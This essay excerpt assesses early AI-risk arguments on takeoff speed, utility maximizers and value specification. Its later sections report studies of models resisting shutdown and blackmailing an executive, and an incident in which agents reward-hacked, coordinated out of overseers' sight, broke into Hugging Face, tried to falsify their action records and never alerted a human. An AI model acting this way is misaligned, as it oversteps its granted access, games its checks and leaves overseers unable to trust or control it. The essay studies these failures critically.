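| Mistakes | The first serious one may be the last | People can learn from weaker systems |
| Hidden aims | The AI can wait until it is strong | People may catch weaker systems trying |
| Outcome claimed | Existential catastrophe is likely | Human values lose influence, perhaps over decades |

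Adamczewski thought Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether to call the outcome they described an "existential risk". He also listed arguments that don't involve alignment. People might misuse AI, it might make war between great powers more likely, or competition might erode what people value. He thought these dangers were rarely existential. They are also less specific to AI, since other powerful technologies can be misused or lead to war.

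So the claim that AI should be a leading concern still holds without the leap, but the claim that catastrophe is likely needs a new argument. The new arguments were much less detailed than Bostrom's. Someone who moved from Bostrom's argument to Christiano's and kept the same confidence in extinction would need to justify that confidence.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* takes a kinder view of the change, arguing that people lost confidence in a jump without abandoning the older assumptions. Both sides still expected very fast progress once AI matched people at everything, and disagreed about the years before that. This is a fair account of Christiano's view, since he said much the same in an interview. But trial and error would have to work during those earlier years, so the disagreement affects how dangerous the process is.

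### "Few thought it certain"

Another reader of Adamczewski's summary objected that many people moved by the older arguments had always put the chance of a jump below 50%, perhaps well below, and had prepared for it because the stakes were so high. The reader admitted not knowing how many people this described.

The reply is a better defense of those who acted on the argument than of those who wrote it. Yudkowsky had expected the fast case since 2001, and in 2008 he called a gradual takeoff unlikely, comparing it to flying through a "keyhole". Bostrom more carefully judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely. His moderate class includes takeoffs of several years, so he would not be wrong if AI passed from human level to far beyond it between 2030 and 2033.

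A low probability of a leap can justify precautions without making catastrophe likely. Suppose the chance of a leap is 10% and the chance of catastrophe given a leap is 50%. These invented numbers give a 5% chance of catastrophe by this route, which is plenty to worry about. If new evidence cut the chance of a leap to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.5%, and some people might reasonably move to another cause.

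### Fast, discontinuous and concentrated

People often use "fast takeoff" for three different things. Progress is *fast* if a lot happens in a short time. It is *discontinuous* if it breaks sharply from the earlier trend. It is *concentrated* if one project gets most of the gains.

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The researcher Tom Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and at most another year to become significantly superhuman. People had called this kind of forecast "slow takeoff", though it fits Bostrom's category of moderate takeoff.

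*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives historical examples of both gradual and abrupt technological progress. Guns improved through many inventions over centuries, and early ones were worse than crossbows. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly because a chain reaction can't happen until several pieces are all in place.

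In 2008 a small team might have leapt ahead in AI, as the Wright brothers did in flight, because relatively few people were working on the problem. A small team can no longer do this, because many well-funded teams are looking for every useful improvement. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77% (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and even part of that would be a large investment in AI. A discontinuity would now probably have to resemble the nuclear case, with some threshold beyond which AI suddenly becomes much better at improving itself.

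An AI could also be enormously capable without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Grace imagined a company that sells versions of its AI to many organisations, with each version working towards its customer's goals. The AI would then do much of the world's work, but no single owner would control it. Conversely, a few companies could gain such an advantage without any leap, by coming to dominate the world's computing power through years of steady growth.

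### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff again in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his test for this, which is that world output should double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, and doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky expected the world to end before any such period. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, so both thought a leap was possible but disagreed about how likely it was.

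They had trouble finding a question that would test their views soon, but eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for top school students. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

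In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model followed the contestants' rules, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet. A prediction market on the question later paid out on "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

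The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, and a factor of two is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, at 67% to 33%, and someone who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour him by two to one.

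Even that may be too generous, because both men had thought about the Olympiad only briefly. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He suspected that most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. One commenter gave 30%, based only on a hunch that the problem was easier than people thought. By the same measure, that commenter earned almost two bits against Christiano, more than Yudkowsky did, without a theory of takeoff.

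The result is also weak evidence about a leap. Christiano wrote beforehand that little money had gone into automated theorem proving and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would reveal little about progress in crowded fields. He still said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being less surprised by how quickly AI improved at mathematics, but the forecasts did not test whether one project would leave the others behind.

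### The record so far

If AI had leapt ahead, broad measures of ability should show it. The scores below are on the Epoch AI index described earlier. They come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Release | Index | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
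| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch estimates that the top score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, but no release rose far above the trend. The strongest models have gained 14 to 16 points a year for the last two years, roughly what a fast, continuous takeoff would look like in its early stages. The index covers only abilities that have been tested, so it could miss a leap in something else.

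METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which is still an eightfold increase every year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) then estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The series therefore stops being useful as systems approach the work that might set off a leap.

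Scores on single tests have jumped much more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026 and 30% in July. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. So some of the jump came from the tools around the model.

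Even a steady improvement can make a score jump. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of the puzzles (0.6^10). At 90% a step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. People usually cite this as a reason not to read too much into benchmark jumps, but it also gives Yudkowsky a good reply. If running a whole research programme without help takes a long chain of correct steps, AI could become able to do it quite suddenly through steady gains in reliability.

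Recent benchmark scores are better evidence against concentration. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models each held the top ARC-AGI-3 score at some point between March and September 2026. On an overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points in early September, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 by the end of the month. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were further back. Xiaomi says its model, whose release SiliconANGLE covered in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026), scores 46.3, slightly ahead of two other open models at 45 and 44. That leaves a real gap, but several developers are close behind the leaders.

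Public rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves, such as the one OpenAI shelved in September, so a company could build up a large private lead that outsiders would see only afterwards. But the size of a lead in months matters less than how quickly the leader is improving. If ability doubles every four months, a company six months ahead is about 2.8 times as capable as its rival. For a six-month lead to give Christiano's 10,000-fold advantage, ability would have to double about every two weeks, roughly nine times as fast as METR's horizons have been growing. The comparison is rough because task horizons are not the same as productivity, but it suggests how much faster progress would have to become before an ordinary lead turned into a decisive one.

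## Machines that maximize a single goal

A project that pulled far ahead would threaten others only if someone, or the AI itself, used the lead against them. The early writers expected an AI to do this even if its makers meant well. They pictured it as a *utility maximizer*, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score on one fixed scale of value. Such an agent would push people aside whenever that raised the expected score.

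### Drives and paperclips

Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" begins with a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot. A robot that chooses actions only by their effect on winning will resist being unplugged, because it would then win no more games, and will resist having its goal rewritten, because it would then win fewer. It will also try to get more money, electricity and computing power, because these would improve its play. Nobody has to program these aims, because they follow from the goal of winning at chess.

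In his 2012 thesis of instrumental convergence, Bostrom kept Omohundro's drives and added the development of better technology. His best-known illustration comes from a 2003 essay, where he imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth, then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. Limiting the goal doesn't obviously help. In *Superintelligence* he pointed out that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had done so, and might keep using resources to recount them.

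Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is chosen at random, with each of the four outcomes equally likely to score highest, staying on is the better choice for three goals in four. If staying on offers 99 outcomes, it is better for 99 goals in 100.

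The mathematics shows how many possible goals reward staying on, not how many actual AI systems will try to stay on. It supports Omohundro only if the agent chooses perfectly and its goal could be anything. Developers don't assign goals at random, and their training might favour goals for which being switched off is acceptable.

### The money pump

The early writers also needed a reason to think that a capable AI would be a maximizer, and they found one in an old argument about circular preferences.

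Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with item A and $100, and a trader offers it one swap after another.

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A | $100 |
| 1 | A and $1 | B | $99 |
| 2 | B and $1 | C | $98 |
| 3 | C and $1 | A | $97 |

After three trades the agent has the item it started with and $3 less. After 99 trades it has item A and $1, and one more trade leaves it with item B and no money. No set of scores could describe these preferences, because B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C.

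Now suppose another agent values A at $10, B at $12 and C at $13. It will pay up to $2 to trade A for B and up to $1 more to trade B for C, but nothing to go back to A. A trader can get at most $3 from it, in return for an item it values at $3 more. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this kind of reasoning to choices between gambles. They proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single score.

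Omohundro and Yudkowsky concluded that a capable AI would notice where its preferences made it lose resources, remove the inconsistencies, and become a utility maximizer. But a trader can exploit circular preferences with a money pump only if the trader knows the agent's preferences and the agent doesn't anticipate the trades. An agent that looks three trades ahead can refuse the first one and keep its circular preferences.

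The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) identifies another gap. Some agents may have no preference between two options. Someone who can't rank a job in Paris against a very different job in Rome might swap the Paris job for the Rome job, then swap that for the same Paris job at $1,000 less, and so lose $1,000 for nothing. Thornley's remedy is a rule never to take an option worse than one already turned down. The rule prevents the loss without requiring the person to rank the two jobs.

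### Every behaviour maximizes something

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018). Any behaviour can count as maximizing something. Even a harmless robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect utility maximizer if the history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does scores 1 and every other history scores 0.

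Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, made a similar argument in 2019. If an agent's preferences are about the state of the world at a given time, the coherence argument applies only to agents that don't care how that state came about. If its preferences are about whole histories, every agent counts as coherent. Either way, the mathematics doesn't imply that a capable AI will seize resources. To predict that, we must also assume that the AI's score depends on something like the number of paperclips in the world and not on how the AI behaves while making them.

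Defenders can accept this and reply that customers want results. A company that buys an AI to increase its profits wants a change in the world, and an AI that wastes money and effort will produce less of that change. This is a reasonable answer, but the pressure then comes from the market rather than from logic. Shah himself thought people might build goal-directed AI for economic reasons.

The market can also favor machines that don't single-mindedly pursue a goal. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that no physical machine can be a true utility maximizer, because the calculations are impossibly long. Real systems lie on a range, with a thermostat near one end and, near the other, a system that would upgrade your house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks a lot of useful work could come from "weak pseudo-agents",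 which reliably help to bring about an outcome without looking for strange new ways to do it. A machine built from a huge number of rules like "if the body is in the hallway, move north" could tidy a house, and nothing in it would make it more single-minded.

If maximizers are as hard to direct as the early writers believed, their customers would notice smaller failures long before any catastrophe and would buy less ambitious systems instead. Grace adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. But some of the harm would fall on other people, so customers might still buy more single-minded systems than is good for society.

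Grace also doubts that an AI correcting its own preferences would necessarily become more consistent. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences still form a circle. Grace suspects that such repairs succeed more often than they fail but admits to not knowing. The coherence argument also doesn't establish how strong the pressure toward consistency is, or how single-minded an AI must be to cause a disaster, which are both questions of fact.

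In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether powerful AI had to be an agent with lasting goals. He described AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources, that together could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including research on better AI. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that systems that only give advice would lose out to agents, because agents can act faster than people can approve each step and can learn from what happens.

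Branwen and Drexler have each been partly right so far. Grace wrote in 2022 that if the objection about goal-directedness held, demand would be mostly for systems like the text generator GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output. By 2026 the leading companies were selling agents and training them to work for hours without help, as Branwen expected. But these agents usually get a particular task and a budget, and they stop when the task is done, which is close to Drexler's description.

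### Consistent answers and wrong answers

Researchers can test some of this directly on language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving somebody's life, and asked which they preferred. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then tried to fit a single score to each outcome. Larger models answered more consistently, and the scores predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a circle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

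A model that answered at random would show circular preferences among three outcomes a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to the three pairwise comparisons are circular. The trend is therefore real and large. One would also expect it from the coherence argument, although nobody had exploited these models' inconsistencies to train them out.

Critics doubted that the answers revealed lasting preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent values changed a lot with small changes in how they asked the questions. They paid particular attention to forced choices, which can make a preference appear where there is none because a model can't answer that two options are equal. Consistent answers could also come from the human writing the models learned from, since a model that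 has learned how people usually rank outcomes will rank them consistently without trying to bring any of them about. Mazeika's group did find that the largest models chose the option with the higher fitted score in most open-ended questions, but choosing an answer in a survey is very different from acting to change the world.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes rather than preferences. They asked whether stronger models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes.

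Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has an average squared error of 16, and all of it is bias. A model that alternates between 6 and 14 also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is right, so all of its error is variance. The paper defines *incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

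Models became less coherent when they reasoned for longer. Larger models were more coherent than small ones on easy tasks, but equally or less coherent on the hardest tasks. In a separate experiment, Hägele's group trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a goal. As the networks grew, they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The group concluded that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

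This is weaker evidence against the paperclip picture than it seems. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, total error drops from 20 to 3, but incoherence rises from 20% to 67%. Getting a science question wrong is also different from pursuing a goal. The method shows that models often fail erratically on hard tasks, but not what a model does when it has a clear aim and the ability to reach it.

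### Tests with the off switch

Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged, and in 2025 several groups tested whether language models would do something similar. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave 13 models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. In more than 100,000 trials, several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when told not to, and in the worst case a model did so in 97% of trials.

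The results depended heavily on wording. Models interfered more when the instruction to allow the shutdown was less clear, or when the text included a statement that they would never run again. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were trying to finish the maths because somebody had asked them to. When the researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, the models they tested complied every time.

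An agent that resists shutdown to finish a task fits Omohundro's account, in which self-protection always serves some other goal. But he also thought the drive would appear unless somebody explicitly counteracted it, and here a clear sentence was enough to do that in some models. The tendency is therefore weaker than a maximizer's drive would be, because a maximizer would treat the sentence as an obstacle.

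In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by putting them in charge of email at fictional firms. In one story, the model learns from the emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials, and two other companies' models did so in about 80%. When the story contained neither a threat to replace the model nor a conflict with its assigned goal, the models didn't blackmail the executive.

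Those comparisons show that the threats depended on the situation, as instrumental convergence implies, but the researchers' scenario left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that this was a test. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared this kind of research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. The criticism is fair for models' behavior in fictional offices, but it became harder to apply in July 2026, when agents' actions affected a real company.

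### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Outside investigators later worked at OpenAI for six days, studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI under control.

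OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and between July 8 and July 13 they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

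The trouble usually started when an agent was given an impossible task. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way, and an agent stuck on one of these would look for another way to pass. Getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend is called *reward hacking*. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they had read the paper that introduced the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer.

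OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist in the form they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. METR used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents wrote down when they joined the attack at its busiest time, and an agent could give more than one.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
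|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main reason for about 60 of the 100. Earlier reports had said the agents were trying to get the answer key. METR's finding is less reassuring, because the agents already had the answers. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

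### How the agents worked together

One agent with an impossible task set up the main message board and later handed its notes to a newer copy with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent divided the work among others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. Agents set up personal mailboxes and conventions for pausing or vetoing plans. These didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing, and went ahead.

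Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Coordinators looked for agents that had little budget left or had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer too early, and pressured them to volunteer. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated and then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In other cases, agents shared what they had found with no visible benefit to their own tasks.

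Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few acted on these concerns, including one that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be manipulating a real person. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack joined in. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

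The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the records contain small tests of this. The agents aimed almost all of this effort at the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people.

METR acknowledges that it could have missed a lot. Its three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look better organised or better intentioned than they were. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded its safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*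 (Greenblatt, 2026), the scope also excluded a later attack in which agents compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### Rogue agents or careless engineers

A popular account, Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), made the incident sound like a novel about secret AI civilizations that rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that the agents had not wanted, felt or sacrificed anything, and that this description distracted people from OpenAI's poor precautions. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints the objection and agrees with it.

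Seth is right that nothing in the records shows experience, but the early argument never depended on machines having any. A chess program can be trying to take an opponent's queen in the sense that matters to the opponent, and Omohundro's robot resists unplugging whether or not it experiences anything. The description "The agents were seeking information about the scorer" is useful in the same way, because it predicts what they did next.

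Other sceptics blamed the engineers. Scientific American quotes the researcher Stephen Casper, who thought the test "was not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, who thought that in several cases the front door had been left open. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and that they were coordinating as instructed. Like El Louadi, he thinks that alarming stories about AI help the companies that sell it. The suggestion that OpenAI staged the attack as marketing is much weaker because, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out, the company took several days to notice the attack, and law enforcement became involved.

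Poor precautions explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them went on with something that many had described in writing as out of scope. The record only partly supports Higgins on coordination. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, although one of its researchers told METR that the company had trained them to collaborate in some other situations. Patel reports that OpenAI had also trained the model to be highly persistent, so that it would keep working on problems that seemed impossible.

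Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University, gave the most useful sceptical description. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode quotes him as saying that the models were given an objective and "pursued that objective further than their operators anticipated", which he thought fundamentally different from an AI deciding to rebel. But the early writers did not predict a rebellion either. The Singularity Institute's 2010 paper specifically rejected rebellion in favour of indifference, and a model that pursues its objective further than anybody anticipated is a small-scale version of the paperclip story. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* also accepts that in some sense the AI did what OpenAI told it to do, but still counts it as a misaligned AI going rogue.

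The economist Daron Acemoglu proposes a rival explanation in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). He sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models will escape human control. In his view, companies train models to score highly on imperfect measures, such as task completion or user approval, and this produces cheating, flattery and overconfidence. He recommends simpler measures and AI for narrower tasks.

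### What the early picture got right

The Hugging Face attack changed some minds. The economist Gans (2026) had doubted the paperclip scenario and argued for waiting until there was evidence of harm, and in *It's worse* explains that METR's report was that evidence. Cotra, one of the investigators, was also surprised, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack matches the picture drawn by early AI-risk thinkers better in some details than in others, though.

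| | Early picture | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An outcome in the world, pursued without limit | A pass on a test |
| Access and resources | Useful for almost any goal, so the AI seeks them | Agents sought them, mostly for clues about the scorer |
| Self-protection | Nearly every agent protects itself | Some agents gave up their own chances to help others |
| Concealment | The AI hides its aims from people until it is strong | Agents tried to mislead a scorer and wrote their plans down |
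| Number of systems | One | Hundreds of copies, working together |
| Ability | Far beyond human | Highly skilled at hacking, but wrong about the scoring |

The prediction that best matches observed behavior is that agents will seek access. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that an agent with a harmless goal would go after other people's property because it was useful for that goal, and agents trying to pass a test broke into an unrelated company. But it was a hacking test, so the agents would probably have looked for login details whether or not the general thesis is true.

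The prediction of self-protection fits the agents' behavior worst. Agents submitted answers even though doing so normally ended their runs. Defenders could reply that the agents were copies of the same model, so the goal depended on the group's success. That would be a good reply if the agents had all been working on one task, but they had many different tasks and shared an interest in fooling the same scorer.

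Almost none of the early writing prepared readers for the agents' cooperation. In a New York Times column that The Indian Express republished, Kevin Roose described something like a mob, in which no single agent seemed especially reckless but the group drifted into lawlessness. He thinks preventing this may look more like sociology than computer science. The cooperation also complicates the finding that models fail erratically, because when more than 90% of active agents join the same attack, their errors aren't scattered. However, the agents were reading one another's messages, so their actions weren't independent attempts like those in Hägele's experiments, and the group may have been more consistent than any of its members would have been alone.

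Other failures in 2026 looked more erratic. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on November 18 OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent, after its working memory was reset, wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in text had caused this, but wasn't sure. Nothing in the article suggests a goal that copying the email would have served.

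Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects to using the thesis to explain the Hugging Face attack at all. Arepo, who claims no expertise, thinks the idea is too vague to have made meaningful predictions. This criticism is too harsh on Omohundro, who predicted a direction of behaviour that could have failed to appear. But it is a fair criticism of anybody who counts the attack as clear confirmation of the thesis, because the attack may be just as probable under Acemoglu's explanation.

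Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at agents whose tasks were possible. If convergence is the main cause, those agents should also seek access and computing power, since these help with any task. If the cause is training that rewards a pass and discourages giving up, misbehaviour should be concentrated among agents that cannot pass honestly. METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, which favours the training explanation. Moreover, OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them. But METR studied only agents that had used the board, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others found it and did not use it.

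## Giving a machine human values

Whether a capable machine does harm depends on its goal, so the early writers also had to explain why well-meaning people would give it a bad one. They answered that human values are too complicated to give to a machine easily. In 2023 people began to argue about what that answer had meant. Critics thought language models were evidence against it, the early writers replied that the critics had misread it, and both sides quoted the same early texts.

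### The burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary "Outcome Pump", a device that makes chosen outcomes more likely by resetting time when something else happens. If it resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, a fair coin will end up showing tails 99 times in 100.

The pump's owner uses a wheelchair and can't rescue his mother from a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he shows it her photo and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear of the building, which satisfies the setting. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He could go on adding conditions for ever, because he also cares about her health, her state of mind and how the rescue affects other people. Yudkowsky concluded that "there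 is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the rest. A mind with nearly every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Bostrom gave similar examples in *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goal was to make people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and if its makers forbade it to touch the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

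Many readers took these stories to mean that the hard part would be writing human values down. Nobody can list everything they care about, and a machine that maximizes an incomplete list will sacrifice whatever is missing.

### GPT-4 as a judge of right and wrong

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 is evidence against that claim because it usually does what people mean, not just what they literally ask, and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

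Barnett uses *value specification* to mean giving people an explicit function they can consult, which rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. This requires more than an AI that knows what people value, since such an AI might still lie about it or say nothing. Getting a machine to *care*, so that it acts on those ratings, is a separate task. In his view, the writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had said that both tasks would be hard, and GPT-4 had made specification look much easier. He did not accuse the early writers of expecting an AI to be ignorant of human values.

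Developers could use such a function to train other systems by asking a language model whether each result is good or bad and rewarding the system accordingly. Barnett thought a strategy like this had a better than even chance of producing safe AI at about human level, though he listed several problems that developers would still have to solve. One was that a human-level description of values might have strange flaws that appear only when something optimizes it to the extreme.

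A sceptic in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* replied that people could always have telephoned a stranger to ask what is good, and that nobody thought this solved part of the problem. The comparison is unfair to Barnett, because a stranger is slow and doesn't know the circumstances, whereas a language model can quickly rate millions of results during training. But the sceptic had a point about quality, since a judge no wiser than a stranger may be a poor guide for a machine much cleverer than people.

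### Why knowing is easier than caring

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because someone would have to put all of it into the machine's preferences, which is harder than putting in something simple. He compared good predictions to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might need them, but better bearings are no reason to expect one soon.

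Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, explained why beliefs and preferences might differ in this way. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about chemistry too, and its mistakes will show. But an AI can be just as good at chemistry without caring about people.

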